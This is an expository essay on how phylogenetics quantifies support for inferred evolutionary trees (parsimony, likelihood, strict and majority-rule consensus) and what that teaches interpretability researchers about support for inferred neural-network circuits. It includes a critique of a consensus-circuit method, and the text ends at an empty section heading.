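# What phylogenetics teaches about quantifying support for inferred model mechanisms

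## How evolutionary trees and neural circuits are inferred

Phylogenetics is the branch of biology that reconstructs how species, genes or genomes descend from common ancestors, usually as an evolutionary tree. Biologists infer the tree from anatomy and DNA because nobody observed the events it describes. For more than forty years, they have argued about what number to write beside each branch to show how strongly the evidence supports it. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, now has a similar problem. Its researchers infer circuits, which are subsets of a network's components and connections that supposedly carry out a given behaviour, but they have usually reported one circuit with no measure of support for its parts.

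That gap matters more once people act on the results. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic has shifted from the long-term aim of fully explaining networks to safety work that should bring benefits within about 18 months, including investigating why a model misbehaved.

### From an alignment to a tree

The tips of an evolutionary tree are called taxa, and they can be species, genes or whole genomes. To compare them, a biologist lines up their DNA or protein sequences in a table called an alignment, with one row per taxon. Each column is called a site. Here is an invented alignment of six sites for four apes.

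| Taxon | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 | Site 4 | Site 5 | Site 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | A | G | T | C | A | C |
| Chimpanzee | A | G | T | T | G | C |
| Gorilla | A | A | C | C | G | G |
| Orangutan | A | A | C | T | G | G |

Cutting any branch of a tree divides the taxa into two groups, and biologists call that division a split. With four taxa, only the internal branch is of interest, and it can pair human with chimpanzee, gorilla or orangutan. So there are three candidate topologies, or branching patterns. They are unrooted, meaning they don't specify where the oldest point lies. Other evidence places the orangutan outside the group formed by the other three, so the root goes on its branch. Rooting the tree turns splits into clades, each made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. If the human–chimpanzee split is right, the rooted tree has a clade of human and chimpanzee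 nested inside a clade of human, chimpanzee and gorilla.

Parsimony scores each candidate tree by the smallest number of DNA changes on it that could have produced the alignment. Site 1 needs no change on any of the three trees and site 5 needs one on all of them, so neither helps to choose between them. Sites 2, 3 and 6 each need one change if human is paired with chimpanzee, and two otherwise. Site 4 needs one change if human is paired with gorilla, and two otherwise. The totals are 6 changes for human with chimpanzee, 8 for human with gorilla and 9 for human with orangutan. Parsimony therefore selects the first tree, which implies that a change happened twice at site 4.

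Maximum likelihood scores a tree by the probability of the alignment given that tree. This takes a substitution model, a set of probabilities for one DNA letter turning into another along a branch of given length. The simplest, the Jukes–Cantor model, makes all such changes equally likely. On a branch with 0.1 expected changes per site, a letter has a 90.6% chance of being the same at the far end and a 3.1% chance of being each of the other three. Nobody knows the ancestors' letters, so the analyst sums the probability of a column over every combination of them. With all five branches set to that length, the column at site 2 comes out about 15 times as probable on the human–chimpanzee tree as on either rival. Treating sites as independent, the analyst multiplies across them:

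$$L(T)=\prod_i P(\text{site}_i \mid T)$$

Three sites each favour the human–chimpanzee tree by a factor of 15, and one favours the human–gorilla tree by the same factor, so the whole alignment is about 225 times as probable on the first tree as on the second. Real software also fits the branch lengths separately for each tree before comparing them. *The Astrobiology Primer* (2006) lists a third family of methods alongside these two, called distance methods, which reduce the alignment to one number for each pair of taxa and fit a tree to those numbers.

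Scoring every possible tree soon becomes impossible as taxa are added. A new taxon can attach to any existing branch or above the root, so each addition multiplies the number of trees, by a larger factor each time. There are 3 rooted trees for three taxa, 15 for four, 105 for five, 34,459,425 for ten and about 8 × 10²¹ for twenty. Programs therefore start from a plausible tree, rearrange its branches, keep changes that improve the score and stop when they find no more improvements. The result is the best tree the search found, which may not be the best possible tree.

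### From prompts to a circuit

Most circuit research is on transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer's main components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and MLP blocks, which process information at each position. Every component reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes this structure as a graph in which heads and blocks are the nodes and an edge exists wherever one component reads what an earlier one wrote. A circuit is a subset of that graph.

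Researchers use patching to find out which edges matter for a behaviour. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, give an example from grammar. The clean prompt is "The book on the table", which takes a singular verb, and the corrupted prompt is "The books on the table", which takes a plural one. The measured quantity is the network's probability for singular verbs minus its probability for plural ones. The researcher runs the network on both prompts and records its internal activity, then runs the clean prompt again with a single edge carrying the signal from the corrupted run. If the measured quantity falls from 0.70 to 0.28, that edge has an effect of −0.42 on this prompt.

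Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, write the score of an edge *e*, for a clean prompt *x* and its corrupted partner *x′*, as

$$S(e,x,x')=Y(x,M_e(x'))-Y(x,M_e(x))$$

where *Y* is the measured quantity and *M_e* is the signal on the edge. The target is the average of this score over all the prompts that count as instances of the behaviour. The researcher has only a sample of them, and averages over that. Here are invented scores for four edges and three prompts.

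| Edge | Book | Key | Dog | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A → output | −0.42 | −0.38 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Head B → output | −0.30 | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.14 |
| Head C → output | −0.05 | −0.20 | −0.11 | −0.12 |
| Block D → output | 0.01 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

To get a circuit from these means, we need a selection rule that decides which edges to include. If the rule keeps the two edges with the largest absolute means, the circuit contains heads A and B. If it keeps every edge with a mean at or above 0.10, the circuit also includes head C.

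The numbers are much larger in a real network. GPT-2 small, an old and modest language model that is a standard test case, has 32,491 edges by the count in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), and the number of possible subsets of those edges is 9,781 digits long. Exact scoring takes two runs per edge for each prompt, or about 65 million runs for 1,000 prompts, so most researchers approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all edges at once from the network's gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes in each signal. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradients over several steps between the corrupted and the clean prompt. An older method, ACDC, patches edges directly instead of estimating their effects, and removes those with little effect one after another.

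Published circuits vary widely in size. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use as references a circuit of 24 edges for completing Python documentation, one of 235 for naming a year later than a given year, and one of 963 for indirect object identification. In this last task, the network must complete a sentence such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

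Researchers usually check a finished circuit by measuring its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the whole network's behaviour. Wu and colleagues measure this while holding every edge outside the circuit at its activity on the corrupted prompt. Suppose going from the corrupted to the clean prompt moves the full network's measured quantity from −0.60 to 0.70, and the circuit's from −0.60 to 0.57. Faithfulness is then the circuit's change divided by the full network's, 1.17/1.30, or 0.90.

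Some recent work replaces MLP blocks with a second network that researchers train to reproduce the blocks' outputs with only a few units active at a time. These units are called learned features, and many of them match a recognisable concept such as "Texas". *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses them to construct an attribution graph, which shows how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the output for one prompt. The researchers then prune the graph to its most influential parts.

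### How far the two problems match

Set side by side, the two procedures line up as follows.

| Evolutionary trees | Neural circuits |
|---|---|
| Site | Prompt, with its corrupted partner |
| Clade | Edge |
| Tree | Circuit |
| Substitution model | Choice of intervention |
| Search through candidate trees | Pruning rule |

The analogy holds better in some rows than in others. Sites and prompts are both repeated observations that an analyst adds up evidence over, but researchers write the prompts, often from a handful of templates, whereas evolution produced the sites. The fourth row is a looser match. A substitution model is a claim about how DNA changed and can be false, whereas an intervention is closer to a choice of question. Patching in the signal from "The books on the table" and patching in an average signal over many prompts test an edge against different alternatives, and neither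 is wrong. The entries in the last row differ in what gets scored. Parsimony and likelihood compare whole trees, and a clade is in the answer because the winning tree contains it, whereas attribution methods score edges one at a time and then assemble the circuit.

A more serious mismatch is that a set of species has one history of descent, although single genes can have their own, whereas a behaviour may have several mechanisms at once. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced the answer, Austin, to two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They also found a shortcut working alongside those steps. Wu and colleagues extracted a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two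 groups according to sentence template, and the groups shared almost no edges. An edge that appears half the time may therefore be an uncertain part of a single mechanism, or it may clearly belong to one of two mechanisms.

Clades also constrain one another in a way that edges hardly do. Two clades can belong to the same rooted tree only if one contains the other or they share no taxa, so a tree with human and chimpanzee as a clade cannot also have chimpanzee and gorilla as one. Five taxa allow 25 possible clades of two to four members, but a fully branching tree contains exactly three of them. If one clade appears in 70% of a collection of trees, any clade that conflicts with it can appear in at most 30%, so high support for one is also evidence against the other. An edge that appears in 70% of a collection of circuits does not in itself limit how often any other edge can appear. The algorithm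 may drop edges that lead nowhere, and a fixed circuit size means that including one edge can exclude another, as with heads B and C in the example, but that size limit comes from the analyst, not the network.

The last difference favours interpretability. Biologists cannot rerun the past with one ancestor altered, but researchers can alter a network and rerun it as often as they like. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is direct evidence that the Texas step has a causal role, and no sequence alignment can provide that kind of evidence for a clade.

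### Three questions for a support number

If an edge is labeled 90%, a reader might take this to mean that the edge would turn up again with fresh prompts (recurrence), that it survives a change in the analyst's settings (robustness), or that it is part of the mechanism (truth). A number that measures one of these may not measure the others.

A result recurs if the same method finds it again in different data. In the invented scores above, dropping the "book" prompt changes head B's mean to −0.06 and head C's to −0.155, so the two-edge circuit includes head C instead of head B, even though the network and method are the same. Méloux and colleagues treat this as ordinary sampling variance and find a lot of it in real circuits. In a tree, the grouping of human with chimpanzee recurs if another stretch of DNA from the same apes produces it again.

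Robustness is whether a result holds when the analyst's choices change but the data do not. For example, moving the threshold from two edges to a cutoff of 0.10 added head C to the circuit, with the prompts held fixed. In *CIRCUS*, Parekh (2026) treats this dependence on the pruning threshold as the main defect of current practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* defines an analysis by eight choices: the search objective, how activity is replaced, the source of the corrupted inputs, the metric, the size threshold, the wording of the prompts, the random seed and the graph's level of detail. The seed in that study determines which prompts are sampled, so varying it tests recurrence, and a single percentage taken over all eight choices would mix recurrence with robustness. Biologists usually assess the two separately. *The Astrobiology Primer* explains that bootstrap percentages, the most common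 support values on trees, measure what the data support under one model of evolution and one method. Testing whether a clade survives a change of model takes a separate analysis.

Truth is the hardest of the three to establish, because a result can recur and be robust even when the whole approach is biased. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) cites reports that standard interpretability methods produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. A circuit can also get a high faithfulness score without being the true mechanism. Cutting it off from the rest of the network changes its components' inputs, and it can score well because it works well on those altered inputs. Geng and colleagues found circuits that scored higher than the known mechanism of the same size but reproduced substantially less of the network's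 behaviour.

They could recognise those cases only because someone had built the networks to contain a known mechanism. Nobody knows the true circuits in the models that people actually use, so *InterpBench* (2024) supplies small transformers with known circuits. Biologists similarly simulate sequences along a tree they choose and check whether their methods recover it. It is less clear what "true" should mean for a circuit than for a tree, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation.

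## Strict and majority-rule consensus of trees

A phylogenetic analysis often ends with many trees. Several topologies may tie for the fewest changes under parsimony, different genes may support different trees, and the standard ways of measuring uncertainty produce thousands of trees. Biologists usually summarise such a collection with a consensus method, a rule that takes a set of trees with the same taxa and returns one tree. *A Classification of Consensus Methods for Phylogenetics* (Bryant, 2003) dates the first such method to 1972 and surveys the many that followed. The two simplest, strict and majority-rule consensus, are also among the most used.

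The strict consensus tree consists of the clades (or, for unrooted trees, the splits) that appear in every tree of the collection. The majority-rule consensus tree consists of those that appear in more than half of the trees. Bryant illustrates both with three rooted trees of the taxa a, b, c and d.

| Clade | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | no | yes | yes | 2/3 |
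| {a, b, c} | yes | yes | no | 2/3 |
| {b, c} | yes | no | no | 1/3 |
| {a, b, d} | no | no | yes | 1/3 |

No clade appears in all three trees, so the strict consensus is completely unresolved, with four taxa branching from a single point. The majority-rule tree contains {a, b} and {a, b, c}, so it is fully resolved and identical to tree 2.

Biologists call a point with more than two descendant branches a polytomy. In a consensus tree, a polytomy normally means that the input trees disagree about the order of branching there (a "soft" polytomy), not that several lineages arose at the same moment (a "hard" one).

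The strict consensus tree can only lose branches as the collection grows, because each new tree may lack a clade that the others share. Levasseur and Lapointe (2001), in *War and Peace in Phylogenetics*, computed strict and majority-rule consensus trees for 15 published studies, each with two to eight data sets. On average, the strict trees had about 20% of the internal branches of a fully resolved tree, and the majority-rule trees had about 54%. In three studies the strict tree had no internal branches, and two of those three had eight data sets.

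### Why majority splits always fit on one tree

Clades can conflict, so a set of clades chosen by frequency does not obviously form a tree. Splits can also conflict. Two splits are compatible, meaning that some tree contains both, if a side of the first shares no taxa with a side of the second.

Majority rule never has this problem. If two splits each appear in more than half of *k* trees, their counts add up to more than *k*, so at least one tree contains both, and splits in the same tree are compatible.

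This covers pairs, and it extends to larger sets because, by a classic theorem, any set of pairwise compatible splits defines exactly one tree. Fischer and Hendriksen (2021) call this the Buneman theorem in *A survey of the monotonicity and non-contradiction of consensus methods and supertree methods*. The guarantee fails for clades that appear in exactly half the trees. If one of two trees groups a with b and the other groups a with c, each clade has a share of 50%, and the two clades conflict.

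Under the theorem, the majority-rule tree can also differ from every tree in the collection. For example, three unrooted trees on the six taxa a to f might each separate two pairs of taxa. In the first tree, one internal branch separates ab from the other taxa and another separates cd. The second tree separates cd and ef in the same way, and the third separates ab and ef. Each tree's remaining internal branch splits up the third pair. Each pair is therefore separated in two of the three trees, so the majority-rule tree separates all three pairs, which no input tree does.

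The majority-rule tree is still a median of the collection, meaning that it has the smallest total distance to the collection's trees. The distance between two trees here is the number of splits that are in one but not the other (the Robinson–Foulds distance). Bryant credits Barthélemy and McMorris with the proof. If a split appears in *m* of the *k* trees, including it adds *k − m* to the total and omitting it adds *m*, so including it is better exactly when *m* is more than half of *k*. In Bryant's example, the majority-rule tree has a total distance of 4, and the unresolved strict tree has 6.

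Resolving a polytomy in one of the input trees may add branches to the strict or majority-rule consensus, but the new consensus cannot contradict the old one. Resolving a polytomy only adds clades to the input, so no clade's count can go down. Fischer and Hendriksen prove this for both rules.

Two widely used programs, Phylip and PAUP, can add less frequent splits to a majority-rule tree by a method called greedy consensus. The program lists all the splits by frequency and goes down the list, adding each one that is compatible with those it has already accepted. Bryant gives a collection of three trees whose greedy consensus includes a clade that only one of them contains. The program breaks ties in frequency arbitrarily. For example, given one tree that groups a with b and another that groups a with c, Phylip returns one or the other depending on their order in the input file. A greedy tree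 therefore needs to show the frequency of each branch, because a branch's presence alone is very little evidence of support.

### Which tree to report when errors have a cost

The majority-rule tree is a good summary of a collection of trees. *A Justification for Reporting the Majority-Rule Consensus Tree in Bayesian Phylogenetics* (Holder, Sukumaran and Lewis, 2008) gives conditions under which it is also the best estimate to publish. The argument starts from a Bayesian analysis, which assigns each tree a probability given the data, a model and prior assumptions. A program draws a large sample of trees in proportion to those probabilities, and the fraction of sampled trees that contain a split estimates that split's probability, *p*.

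Suppose that every false branch in the published tree costs α, and every true branch missing from it costs 1 − α. Averaging over what the true tree might be, the expected cost of publishing tree *T* is

$$\text{loss}(T)=\alpha\sum_{b\in T}(1-p_b)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{b\notin T}p_b$$

Each split contributes one term to this total, which is α(1 − *p*) if the biologist includes the split and (1 − α)*p* if not. Including it gives the smaller term when α(1 − *p*) < (1 − α)*p*. The α*p* terms cancel, leaving *p* > α. If α is at least 0.5, the splits that meet this condition all have probabilities above one half, so by the earlier proof they fit on a single tree, and that tree has the smallest total.

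The cutoff follows from how much worse it is to publish a false branch than to miss a true one. With α at 0.5, the two errors count equally, and the best tree is the majority-rule tree. With α at 0.9, a false branch counts nine times as much as a missing one, and the best tree keeps only splits with a probability above 0.9. For a split with a probability of 0.8, the expected loss at α = 0.5 is 0.10 if the tree includes it and 0.40 if the tree omits it, so the best tree includes it. At α = 0.9 the losses are 0.18 and 0.08, so the best tree omits it. Holder and colleagues suggest publishing the majority-rule tree with the probabilities marked, so that readers with a stricter standard can ignore the less probable branches.

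The strict rule corresponds to α = 1, where missing a true branch carries no penalty, so a split is worth including only if it is certain. Holder and colleagues point out that no split reaches a probability of exactly 1 under standard models and priors, so the best tree at α = 1 is always the one with no internal branches. A strict consensus of sampled trees may still contain some branches, but only because the sample is finite, so its contents depend on how long the program runs. For example, a split with a probability of 0.999 has a 37% chance of appearing in all of 1,000 independent draws, and about a 0.005% chance of appearing in all of 10,000.

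The derivation fails for trees when α is below 0.5, because two conflicting splits can then both exceed the threshold. Circuits don't have this problem because their edges rarely exclude one another, so an analyst who had a probability for each edge could use the same algebra to keep every edge above α, however low α is. The weak point in applying the derivation to circuits is the assumption that the harm from errors adds up edge by edge. If a signal has to pass through two edges in a row, missing one may do as much damage as missing both.

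### The most probable tree can be a poor choice

An alternative to a consensus tree is the single most probable tree. Holder and colleagues show that publishing this tree is right if a tree with one wrong branch is as bad as a tree with no correct ones. Few biologists think of errors that way, and when partial credit counts, the most probable tree can be a worse choice than a less probable one.

Holder and colleagues' example has five taxa, A to E, and four possible trees with probabilities of 0.27, 0.25, 0.24 and 0.24. The most probable tree pairs A with B and D with E. No other tree has either of those pairs, so each pair has a probability of 0.27. The tree at 0.25 pairs A with E and B with D, and each of the trees at 0.24 shares one of those two pairs. The expected number of correct internal branches is the sum of the pair probabilities, which is 0.98 for the tree at 0.25 and 0.54 for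 the most probable tree. They give the example for the case where only missing branches are penalized, but both trees have two internal branches, so the ranking is the same for every α.

The problem also arises outside contrived cases. O'Reilly and Donoghue (2017), in *The Efficacy of Consensus Tree Methods for Summarizing Phylogenetic Relationships*, simulated 100 anatomical data sets at each of three sizes on a known tree of 36 taxa. They ran a Bayesian analysis on each data set and summarised the sampled trees by majority rule, by the most probable tree, and by the "maximum clade credibility" tree, the sampled tree whose clades have the highest combined probability. These are the average numbers of wrong clades.

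| Characters per data set | Majority-rule tree | Maximum clade credibility tree | Most probable tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.7 | 10.5 | 14.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.03 | 1.69 | 1.72 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

With 100 characters, the majority-rule trees had fewer wrong clades partly because they had fewer clades, on average 22 of a possible 35. A smaller share of their clades was also wrong, 12% against 30% and 42% for the other two. But they missed more true clades. Subtracting the wrong clades leaves about 19 correct ones in the average majority-rule tree and about 24 or 25 in the average maximum clade credibility tree. If we put these averages into Holder and colleagues' cost function, the majority-rule tree scores better whenever α is above 0.4, which includes cases where a missing clade is considered somewhat worse than a false one.

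The differences almost vanish with 10,000 characters, because nearly all the sampled trees then agree, so the choice of summary matters when data are scarce. O'Reilly and Donoghue also analysed 353 anatomical characters of wasps, bees and their relatives. The most probable tree left out a clade with a probability of 0.95, and the smallest group that replaced it had a probability below 0.009. The simulations are a favourable test in one respect, because the data were analysed with the same model that had generated them. They show how well each summary represents sound probabilities, but not what happens when the probabilities are wrong.

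### The dispute over "Against Consensus"

Long before these results, biologists were arguing over whether consensus trees should count as conclusions at all. The argument was mostly about separate data sets. One camp analysed each data set on its own and took a consensus of the resulting trees. The other camp, under the banner of "total evidence", pooled all the data and analysed them once. Barrett, Donoghue and Sober (1991), in *Against Consensus*, sided with pooling. Laid out in steps, the total-evidence case is this:

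1. A conclusion about the tree should rest on all the relevant evidence.
2. The way to use all the evidence is to pool the data and analyse them together.
3. A consensus of separate analyses can contain a clade that the pooled analysis rejects.
4. Therefore a consensus of separate analyses should not be the conclusion.

Barrett and colleagues are best known for the third step, which is surprising at first. Combining two independent data sets that both support a clade does not always increase the support for it. An example with invented numbers shows why. There are five taxa, and every site separates one pair from the other three. Such a site needs one change on a tree that groups that pair together and two on any other tree.

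| Pair | Sites in data set 1 | Sites in data set 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| cd | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| ce | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| ac | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| bd | 2 | 2 | 4 |

A fully resolved tree of five taxa has two pairs, with no taxon in common. In data set 1, the best tree pairs ab and cd and needs 16 changes, while the tree that pairs ac and bd needs 17. In data set 2, the best tree pairs ab and ce and needs 16 changes, while the tree with ac and bd again needs 17. Both best trees have the pair ab, so their strict consensus does too. But in the pooled data, the tree with ac and bd needs 34 changes, and the best tree with ab needs 35. This is because each best tree combines ab with a second pair that the other data set does not support at all, whereas the tree with ac and bd is only one change longer than the best tree in each data set.

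The step is therefore logically sound, and Levasseur and Lapointe's 15 studies give some idea of how often it matters. They compared each consensus tree with a tree built from the pooled data by the same method. None of the strict consensus trees contradicted the pooled tree, and only a few of the majority-rule trees did. This is weaker reassurance than it looks because, as Levasseur and Lapointe note, the strict trees had very few branches that could contradict the pooled tree.

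Bryant accepts the example but rejects the conclusion. He thinks a consensus tree that is not the most parsimonious tree has failed only if it was meant to be. A standard consensus is adequate for showing where two data sets agree and conflict. For minimising changes over all the data, he recommends collecting several good trees from each data set and combining them with a method designed for that purpose. He argues that the mistake is to treat a summary as an inference. Inventors of consensus methods mostly chose them for their combinatorial properties, such as the guarantee that majority splits fit together, and those properties have no bearing on whether a clade is true.

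Bryant considers a consensus to be evidence only when it is accompanied by a model. Under one such model, the trees are independent and would rarely agree by chance. A randomly chosen rooted tree of ten taxa has a 1 in 17 chance of containing a given pair as a clade, so two unrelated trees would both contain it about once in 289 times. Agreement between two trees is therefore some evidence if they come from unrelated data, but may be almost none if they come from the same data.

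Other biologists attacked the claim that pooling is the way to use all the evidence. The principle of using all the evidence comes from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and Lecointre and Deleporte (2004), in *Total evidence requires exclusion of phylogenetically misleading data*, point out that he was writing about knowledge, not procedures for handling data. Knowing that some data are misleading is also evidence. If several unrelated species have independently acquired a high proportion of the letters G and C in one gene, analysing that gene can group them together with apparently strong support, and an analyst who looks only at the pooled result may never find out why. Lecointre and Deleporte recommend analysing the genes separately first, removing data that look misleading, and then pooling the rest. Because they still want a pooled analysis at the end, their objection weakens the case for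 pooling everything but does little to support consensus trees as conclusions. deQueiroz (1993), in *For consensus (sometimes)*, took a middle position, which Levasseur and Lapointe describe as using combined and separate analyses jointly.

Another complaint applied to all consensus trees, however the input trees were produced. Holder and colleagues cite earlier authors who observed that a consensus of equally parsimonious trees often fits the data worse than any of the trees it summarizes. They also cite Wheeler and Pickett, who wrote in 2008 that majority-rule trees might count as statements of support but not as the best-supported hypotheses. Holder and colleagues concede most of this. If every true divergence produces exactly two lineages, a majority-rule tree with a polytomy cannot be completely correct. It can still be the best tree to publish, because it includes the branches that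 are probably right and leaves out those that probably aren't.

The two camps may also disagree less than they seemed to. Bruen and Bryant (*Parsimony via Consensus*, 2008) proved that the number of changes a site needs on a tree equals the number of rearrangements needed to fit the tree to that site. So the most parsimonious tree for the pooled data is a kind of median, the tree with the smallest total distance to the individual sites, just as the majority-rule tree has the smallest total distance to a collection of trees.

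Bryant seems to be right about most uses of consensus, including the one that Barrett and colleagues criticised. Holder and colleagues' result is an exception to his warning, and it meets his own condition because the shares it relies on are probabilities under a stated model. We should therefore check where a collection of trees came from before interpreting its percentages.

Circuit researchers face the same choice whenever they have more than one prompt. In the previous section's invented scores for verb agreement, averaging over the three prompts and keeping the two strongest edges gave heads A and B. If we instead extract a two-edge circuit from each prompt, we get A and B once and A and C twice, so the majority-rule circuit is A and C. The results differ because the average reflects head B's large effect on one prompt, while the majority rule counts only how many of the circuits include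 each head.

### When the larger group of trees wins

The danger of treating shares as probabilities is clearest for equally parsimonious trees. Parsimony gives them all the same score, so it provides no reason to prefer one over another, but a majority-rule consensus still favours whatever most of them have in common. Sumrall, Brochu and Merck (2001), in *Global lability, regional resolution, and majority-rule consensus bias*, found this problem in a study of early echinoderms, the group that includes starfish and sea urchins. One taxon fitted equally well in two places, with very different implications for how the group evolved. One placement was compatible with many more trees than the other, so the majority-rule tree showed only that one. Sumrall and colleagues recommended that biologists stop using majority rule to summarise such results.

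As an example of this bias, suppose that a taxon fits the data equally well in either of two places. With the first placement, one other part of the tree has three equally good arrangements, which makes three trees. With the second, three other parts each have three equally good arrangements, which makes 27. The second placement therefore appears in 27 of the 30 trees, or 90%. It fits the data no better than the first, but it appears in more trees because more of the rest of the tree is uncertain when the taxon is there.

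Serra Silva and Wilkinson (2021), in *On Defining and Finding Islands of Trees and Mitigating Large Island Bias*, found the same effect behind a claim about amphibians. In 2017 Pardo and colleagues described a Triassic fossil, *Chinlestegophis*, and concluded that the worm-like caecilians are only distantly related to frogs and salamanders, contrary to many earlier studies. They supported this with a Bayesian analysis and with a majority-rule consensus of 882 equally parsimonious trees.

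Serra Silva and Wilkinson repeated the parsimony analysis and sorted the trees into "islands", groups in which small rearrangements can turn any tree into any other without leaving the group. There were five islands, with 18, 72, 90, 216 and 486 trees. The largest contained 55% of all the trees, so any split shared by all its members had to appear in the majority-rule tree. The three smallest islands had the traditional grouping of caecilians with frogs and salamanders. Together they held only 180 trees, but these were just as parsimonious as the other 702.

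As in the toy example, larger islands had more areas where the branching could vary locally. The largest had nine and the smallest had four. The correlation between size and the number of such areas was 0.91, which is high but based on only five islands. About 25 internal branches separated the caecilians from their traditional position, and none of them appeared in all 882 trees. The parsimony trees therefore no longer count as independent support for the new arrangement, though the Bayesian result has to be judged separately.

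Serra Silva and Wilkinson propose a separate consensus tree for each island. For the amphibian data, this gave five well-resolved trees that immediately showed the disagreement over the caecilians. The same precaution makes sense for circuits. A majority-rule circuit taken over both groups of verb-agreement circuits from Wu and colleagues would contain the edges of whichever group had more prompts. The researchers choose how many prompts to write from each template, and that choice would in effect determine which mechanism they report.

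## Consensus circuits and the analyst's settings

An analyst can produce a collection of circuits from a single prompt by running the same analysis several times with different settings. Parekh does this in *CIRCUS* and then takes the strict consensus of the collection to separate the stable parts of a circuit from those that depend on arbitrary choices.

The starting point is an attribution graph for one prompt, with learned features as its main nodes. The full graph is too large to read, so the analyst prunes it with two thresholds. A node threshold of 0.6 keeps the most influential nodes until they account for 60% of the influence on the output, and an edge threshold does the same for edges. There is no principled reason to choose 0.6 over 0.8, and the two can give very different circuits. Parekh therefore prunes the same graph at *B* different settings and gives each edge *e* the score

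$$s(e)=\frac{n_e}{B}$$

where *n_e* is the number of settings at which the edge survives. Parekh calls this a stability score. It is an inclusion frequency, the share of runs that select the edge.

Edges with a score of 1 form the strict consensus, or "core". Edges with a middling score but high influence are "contingent", and Parekh interprets them as alternative pathways. Edges with a low score and little influence are "noise". The suggested rule is to reject edges that score below one half.

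Parekh applied the method to two small language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, with short prompts such as "The capital of France is". Parekh used one prompt for the detailed comparison of settings and 20 for most other tests. The table shows the detailed comparison for three settings. "Influence retained" is the share of the full graph's influence on the output that still flows through the pruned graph.

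| Graph | Node threshold | Edge threshold | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tightest setting | 0.6 | 0.95 | 625 | 0.78 |
| Middle setting | 0.8 | 0.98 | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Loosest setting | 0.9 | 0.99 | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Union of all three | | | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Strict consensus | | | 625 | 0.78 |

The strict consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, which is Parekh's headline result.

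Parekh also tested whether the core matters in the network itself. After setting the activity to zero at a random half of the network's locations (combinations of layer and word position), Parekh restored the original activity at the locations of the consensus nodes and measured how far the network's score for the correct next word recovered. Over 20 prompts, the average recovery was 19.4, compared with 6.8 for randomly chosen locations and 1.6 for other locations matched by layer and type of position. The consensus locations did better than the random ones on 18 prompts and better than the matched ones on 17.

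Two variants gave weaker results. When Parekh damaged the network with activity from another prompt instead of zeros, the consensus locations beat the matched ones on only 13 of 20 prompts, which could easily happen by chance. When Parekh zeroed the consensus locations in an intact network, the correct word's score fell by 22.2, but zeroing random locations lowered it by 20.1.

### Why nested settings make the consensus trivial

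In the table, the consensus is identical to the tightest setting and the union is identical to the loosest, because every edge that survives a tighter setting also survives the looser ones. The 40-fold reduction is therefore the ratio between the largest and smallest graphs Parekh chose to make, and running the tightest setting alone would give the same 625 edges.

The Jaccard indices Parekh reports for pairs of these graphs, between 0.025 and 0.27, are also consistent with nesting. If one set contains another, their Jaccard index is the smaller size divided by the larger, and dividing 625 and 6,917 by 25,478 gives 0.025 and 0.27. Parekh instead takes the low overlap to mean that the settings disagree and the consensus is therefore informative.

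Nested settings also weaken some of the supporting checks. One check requires the consensus to retain at least as much influence as the worst single setting. It held for all 20 prompts, but it cannot fail when the settings are nested, because the consensus is then one of the single settings. In another check, Parekh ranked the union's edges by influence and kept the top 625, which retained 0.73 of the influence, against 0.78 for the consensus. The difference is real, but it is between two ways of pruning a graph to 625 edges and does not show that agreement between settings matters. The patching result also comes from the three nested settings, so it is decent evidence that the tightest pruning finds locations that matter, but no evidence that taking a consensus helped.

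With nested settings, s(*e*) is a coarse ranking of edges by influence, because it counts how many of the three cutoffs an edge clears. On average, edges in all three graphs had about 70 times the influence of edges in only one, as we would expect when the cutoffs depend on influence. Reporting the strictest cutoff each edge clears would give the reader more information than the score.

Parekh also pruned the same graph at all 25 combinations of five node thresholds and five edge thresholds. The tightest setting keeps 625 edges, but only 180 edges survive all 25 settings, so the pruned graphs cannot be fully nested. Presumably a looser node threshold lets in new edges, which push some of the old ones below the edge threshold.

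### What the strict consensus leaves out

In the three-setting run, 6,214 contingent edges carried 45% of the total influence of all edges present, almost as much as the core's 47%. Parekh accepts that these edges are not mere noise. However, 2,497 of them survived only one of the three settings, so a reader who followed the suggestion to reject everything below one half would have discarded them.

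Inclusion frequency was also a poor guide to an edge's effect. Parekh deleted edges from the attribution graph one at a time, recalculated the influence on the output and compared the drop with the edge's score. The rank correlation was 0.29, where 1 would mean the two orderings agree perfectly. This should have been an easy test because both quantities come from the same graph, although Parekh reasonably considers a moderate correlation unsurprising when the score has only three possible values.

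Parekh also acknowledges that the consensus can retain slightly less influence, averaged over prompts, than a single middle setting, and presents this loss as a tradeoff for robustness to the thresholds. An analyst therefore needs some reason to accept the loss.

### What the inclusion frequency measures

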